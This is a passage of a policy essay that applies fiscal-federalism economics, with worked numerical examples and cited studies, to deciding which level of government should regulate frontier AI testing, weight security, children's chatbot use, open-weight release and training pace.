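The economist Wallace Oates made a related argument in 1972. Suppose a central government cannot provide a service more cheaply than local ones, and one place's choice does not affect any other. Oates showed that people are then at least as well off, and usually better off, if each place chooses its own level of the service than if all must have the same level. This is because people in different places want different amounts, and a uniform level suits few of them exactly.

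Central governments rarely write a different rule for each place, though in theory they could. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, explains that they do not know what people in each place want, and that political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to give some places more than others. He therefore recommends assigning each service to the lowest level of government whose territory contains both its benefits and its costs, though he calls this a guideline and not a firm principle.

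Frontier models often violate both of Oates's 1972 conditions for local provision. One good testing laboratory costs less than fifty, and a dangerous model can hurt people far from the government that allowed it. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) describes a model by Besley and Coate that covers such cases. Local provision is better when spillovers between two communities are weak, because the gain from fitting a service to local wishes outweighs the harm from spillovers, but central provision is better when spillovers are strong.

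### Two countries, three kinds of rule

In a simple example, two countries regulate AI on a single scale of strictness. The lenient one prefers 2 and the strict one prefers 6. Each country's loss is the squared distance between its actual rule and its preferred one. Each unit of difference between the two countries' rules also causes 2 units of spillover harm, perhaps because developers move risky work to the lenient country and accidents there affect the strict one.

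- With separate rules, each country gets what it wants, but the gap of 4 causes harm of 4 × 2 = 8.
- With a uniform rule of 4, there is no gap, but each country is 2 away from its preference, so the total is 2² + 2² = 8.
- With a minimum standard of 3, the lenient country moves up by 1 and loses 1² = 1. The strict country stays at 6. The gap of 3 causes harm of 6, so the total is 7.

The minimum standard has the lowest cost because moving from 2 to 3 costs the lenient country 1 and prevents harm of 2. Moving from 3 to 4 would cost it another 3 and prevent only 2 more.

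If each unit of gap causes harm *s*, the best minimum is 2 + *s*/2 and the total loss is 4*s* − *s*²/4, until the minimum reaches the strict country's 6.

| Harm per unit of gap | Separate rules | Uniform rule of 4 | Best minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 (none needed) |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 3.75 (minimum of 2.5) |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 7 (minimum of 3) |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 9.75 (minimum of 3.5) |
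| 4 | 16 | 8 | 12 (minimum of 4) |

If there is any spillover, a well-chosen minimum is better than separate rules. The uniform rule becomes the best of the three once the harm exceeds about 2.3 per unit.

The countries might not choose the best minimum, though. The strict country loses nothing when the lenient one becomes stricter, so it would vote for a minimum of 6, which would make the lenient one lose 4² = 16. Crémer and Palfrey (2000), in *Federal Mandates with Local Agenda Setters*, find that minimum standards generally push policy too high.

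A higher level of government can also set a maximum. *Federal Directives, Local Discretion and the Majority Rule* (Loeper, 2013) analyses federal limits that leave some local choice inside them. In the example, limits of 3 and 5 would give a total of only 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. But this result depends on treating every gap as harmful, even one that exists because a country is unusually careful. That assumption is reasonable when the harm comes from incompatible reporting forms. If the harm comes from lax safety rules, forcing the strict country down from 6 to 5 adds to it, and the uniform rule of 4 is also worse than its total suggests. This is a good reason to be wary of using federal preemption to limit how strict state safety laws can be.

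The example also assumes that neither country cares about the harm from the gap. If each suffered half of it and took that half into account, each would move half a unit towards the other. The rules would then be 2.5 and 5.5, and the total would fall to 6.5 even without a common rule. Loeper (2011), in *Coordination in heterogeneous federal systems*, finds that, contrary to the usual view, decentralisation can become the best choice when coordination is very important.

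The example leaves out the cost of enforcement and the fact that real governments differ in size, can cheat in secret and may be weaker than the companies they regulate. It also treats a catastrophe as an ordinary loss, although nobody could undo it and learn from the mistake.

Preferences may change too. Countries might relax their rules to attract developers, a so-called race to the bottom. Oates doubts that such races are common. When the Reagan administration handed some environmental decisions to US states in the 1980s, none of the few studies he cites found that environmental quality or spending on pollution control fell, and there were some signs of a race to the top. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, because a state with lax pollution rules harms its own residents first, whereas a country that hosts a careless developer may get most of the income and only a small part of the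 risk.

### Five decisions

The same reasoning leads to different levels for different decisions about AI.

| Decision | Harm to other countries | Reasons for local differences | Level the reasoning favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | High | Few | National, with first tests by the company and shared methods |
| Protecting weights from theft | Very high | Few | National, with a common minimum for countries that host frontier models |
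| Children's use of chatbots | Low | Many | National or state |
| Open release of weights | Very high for a few models | Many for the rest | International for the most dangerous models, national for others |
| Pace of training | Very high | Few | International, at least the United States and China |

#### Model testing

A developer can test its model first, but only a national government can require the developer to give access to testers who have no stake in selling it. The existing network of government institutes can then spread good testing methods.

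A government mainly protects its own people. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) write in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that badly designed experiments in the summer led to attacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in the United States and Australia. The models were unreleased, so a test just before public release would have come too late. Australian officials had no power over experiments in American laboratories. A US testing law would protect Australians only as far as American officials chose to consider them, unless the two governments agreed to share results and warnings.

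#### Theft of weights

Only the developer can guard its own servers, but a national government can require it to guard them well. Security agencies also know more than most companies about how foreign spies work.

Strict national rules may achieve little if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model in another country. In an invented example, three developers in different countries hold such models, and the yearly chances of theft are 2%, 2% and 20%. The chance that thieves get at least one model is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.80, or about 23%. Halving the risk at both careful developers lowers that chance only to 22%, while halving it at the careless one lowers it to 14%. Countries with frontier developers therefore need a common minimum security standard. Agreeing on one will be hard, because some of the governments involved may be planning to steal the weights themselves.

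#### Children's use of chatbots

Protecting children is the clearest case for local choice. A chatbot's bad advice to a child in Norway does little direct harm in Japan, and countries disagree about how much parents, schools and the state should decide. OpenAI's plan for a federal law would also leave US states free to protect young people.

Many people think a child's basic safety should not depend on where the child lives. *Tobin Meets Oates*, an economics paper, analyses public services when people care about how much everyone gets. It finds that, for a relevant range of such preferences, the most efficient system is a national minimum that local governments can exceed at their own expense. For chatbots, a country could ban the worst practices nationwide and let states or school districts go further. A global version would be harder, because a small country that wants more protection may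 not be able to make a foreign developer provide it.

#### Open release of weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and a country that bans the model cannot keep it out. National rules are therefore not enough for the few models that might help someone kill thousands of people. Most models are far less dangerous, and governments can reasonably weigh their benefits differently.

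Countries without a frontier developer have the most to lose from an international restriction on open-weight models. Anyone with enough chips can run and adapt an open-weight model, while a foreign company can withdraw a closed one, as happened to European businesses in June. If the governments that host the leading closed models also decided which open ones were too dangerous, other countries would have good reason to suspect their motives. The restriction would need a narrow definition of danger, and countries without frontier developers should help write it.

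#### Pace of training

Countries face the same problem as the firms in the two-firm game, so those with frontier developers have to agree on limits. Each would then enforce them at home.

Governments cannot yet verify an international agreement to slow AI development, and they could use the search for a perfect one as an excuse to do nothing. But they can address part of the problem now. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientifically based protocols for AI research. A government could adopt its own rules on how developers isolate experiments and when they must stop one. This might slow its companies somewhat, but far less than a general slowdown would. The need seems considerable, since MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments went wrong.

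### One global body or many?

If a decision needs international rules, governments still have to choose between giving it to one strong body and sharing it among several. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other agreements.

A central body can be powerful enough to influence other agreements. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with World Trade Organization rules. Without a central authority, agreements can contradict each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged replacing ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. A single body is also cheaper to take part in. Small countries and charities cannot send people to dozens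 of meetings, and many separate bodies would compete for the same few AI experts.

However, large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it failed publicly, governments might lose faith in better proposals. Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a bad design could be worse than fragmentation.

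When several international bodies cover the same issue, governments and campaigners can choose the one that suits them, a practice called forum shopping. Rich countries used it to move talks on intellectual property out of a UN trade body and eventually into the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners against landmines also used it to leave a slow forum and get the weapons banned. Forum shopping can help or harm, and powerful countries usually do it more successfully.

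In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) prefer many overlapping bodies, which they call a "network of networks". They compare it to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. Close allies could cooperate deeply while wider groups agreed on less. Some efforts would duplicate others, but Kerry and colleagues think this would create natural experiments. They admit that the internet spread harmful information and that engineers had to repair its security later.

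Policy experiments are less useful if every government waits for another to run them. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2012) models districts that would rather copy a neighbour's good policy than experiment themselves. To discourage copying, a district may choose an experiment that its neighbours find less attractive. A country might likewise design an AI testing scheme around its own companies and laws, which would make the results less useful elsewhere.

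In a follow-up discussion that Brookings summarised in July 2026, some participants said that organisations spend effort reconciling overlapping requirements when they could be improving their safety practices, and that small organisations and public bodies suffer most. They also saw a risk that harmonised rules would be only as strong as the weakest standard everyone could accept. They suggested publishing maps that show which parts of one framework also satisfy another, so that countries could keep different rules without making every company work out the overlaps for itself.

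The internet is a poor comparison for tasks that require power. A message needs only one working route, but adding more bodies doesn't help if none has the right to inspect a data centre. A network suits scientific advice, testing methods and training for officials, where duplication does little harm and new ideas are useful. A limit on training models needs a single system for counting chips, since otherwise a country could choose the most lenient inspector. Cihon and colleagues take no side on design, but they mention a central body for computing hardware as one possibility. If a narrow body like this failed, less would be at risk than if a world agency for all of AI failed.

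### Which risks does no level cover well?

Cihon and colleagues advised governments to watch whether the existing bodies contradict each other, work together and fill gaps. Two projects in 2026 provide some evidence about the gaps.

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 prominent documents, including laws, declarations and company policies, on 29 types of risk. A document got 0 if it did not mention a risk, 1 if it only mentioned it, 2 if it contained specific provisions, and 3 if enforcement backed them. The average across all 609 scores was 0.64. Coverage was weakest for economic risks (0.30) and human and societal risks (0.35), and strongest for alignment and control (1.04). Eleven types of risk, including the loss of human skills and coordination in an international crisis, had almost no coverage in any document.

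Anthropic's scaling policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, and the EU's AI Act scored 1.3. Anthropic's policy scored 0.3 on economic risks, and Google DeepMind's framework scored zero. Franklin argues that companies write detailed rules for risks they already know how to test, and that no company will write binding rules about its own market power.

Franklin reports that no company document scored a 3 on any type of risk, yet Anthropic's policy has a reported average of 2.3. An average cannot exceed its highest component, so either one of these statements is wrong or the group scores are not simple averages. The overall averages are also hard to interpret because they give a declaration the same weight as a law. If one law covered a risk perfectly and the other 20 documents did not cover it at all, the average would be 3 ÷ 21, or 0.14. A low average doesn't prove that a risk is uncovered,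 and the eleven near-total gaps are better evidence of missing coverage. The scores also date from April, before Illinois required audits and the United States and China agreed on a warning channel.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative used an LLM to classify more than 1,000 documents, collected up to 23 March 2026, by the risks they cover. It found that the documents most often covered security weaknesses, failures of governance, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency. They least often covered AI welfare and rights, risks from several AI agents interacting, economic and cultural losses, concentration of power, and environmental harm.

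Most of these documents are American, and many are only proposals. The LLM also tended to mark a risk as covered when a document merely used the language of governance. According to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that maintains the collection, researchers in the pilot compared five LLMs with six human reviewers on just six documents. A full validation is still under way.

Both projects find weak coverage of economic harm, and the finding is more credible because they used very different methods. A large limitation is that both looked mainly at documents about AI, so they mostly miss ordinary laws on employment, welfare and competition, which apply whether or not AI caused the problem.

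Oates's work suggests that national governments should have the main responsibility for dealing with lost jobs. A city that gives generous help to the poor may attract more people who need it, while richer taxpayers leave. It also cannot revive its economy with a tax cut, because residents will spend much of the money elsewhere. Responsibility for limiting concentration of power is harder to assign, because a developer's home government may benefit from having the world's dominant AI company. Competition authorities in large foreign markets, such as the EU, have less reason to protect that company.

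### Better institutions and a more resilient society

Assigning a decision to the right level achieves little if the institution at that level cannot carry it out. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that existing institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform. They expect AI to transform society, but more slowly than its capabilities improve, because people and organisations take time to change.

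Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They ask how regulators could make testing faster and more efficient, whereas some people conclude from the delay that AI will make little difference. Similar questions apply to AI governance. A national incident office is at the right level to receive a warning about a dangerous model, but the warning will be wasted if the office has no engineers or must wait a month for permission to share it.

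They also call resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. In the Lyon hospital, for example, staff who could switch quickly to manual controls might have saved the patient. Much of this work falls to hospitals, banks and water companies, which are not in the three-level picture.

Resilience could reduce the need for agreement between governments by letting countries safely tolerate larger differences between their rules. If better defences in the two-country example cut the harm per unit of gap from 2 to 1, the total harm from separate rules would fall from 8 to 4, and the best minimum standard would drop from 3 to 2.5. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, restrictions on open weights can only provide time to build these defences.

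Their view of the pace of change depends partly on a gap between tasks where success is easy to check, on which AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended research. They report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by frontier agents. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, but this estimate concerned well-specified tasks, so it does not contradict their view. If AI soon becomes good at open-ended research as well, governments will have less time for reform.

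Relying on resilience is also a problem because, if organisations adapt slowly to AI, they will probably be slow to defend themselves against it too. A hospital may need years to replace its old computers, while a criminal who obtains a stolen model can use it to attack them the same day.
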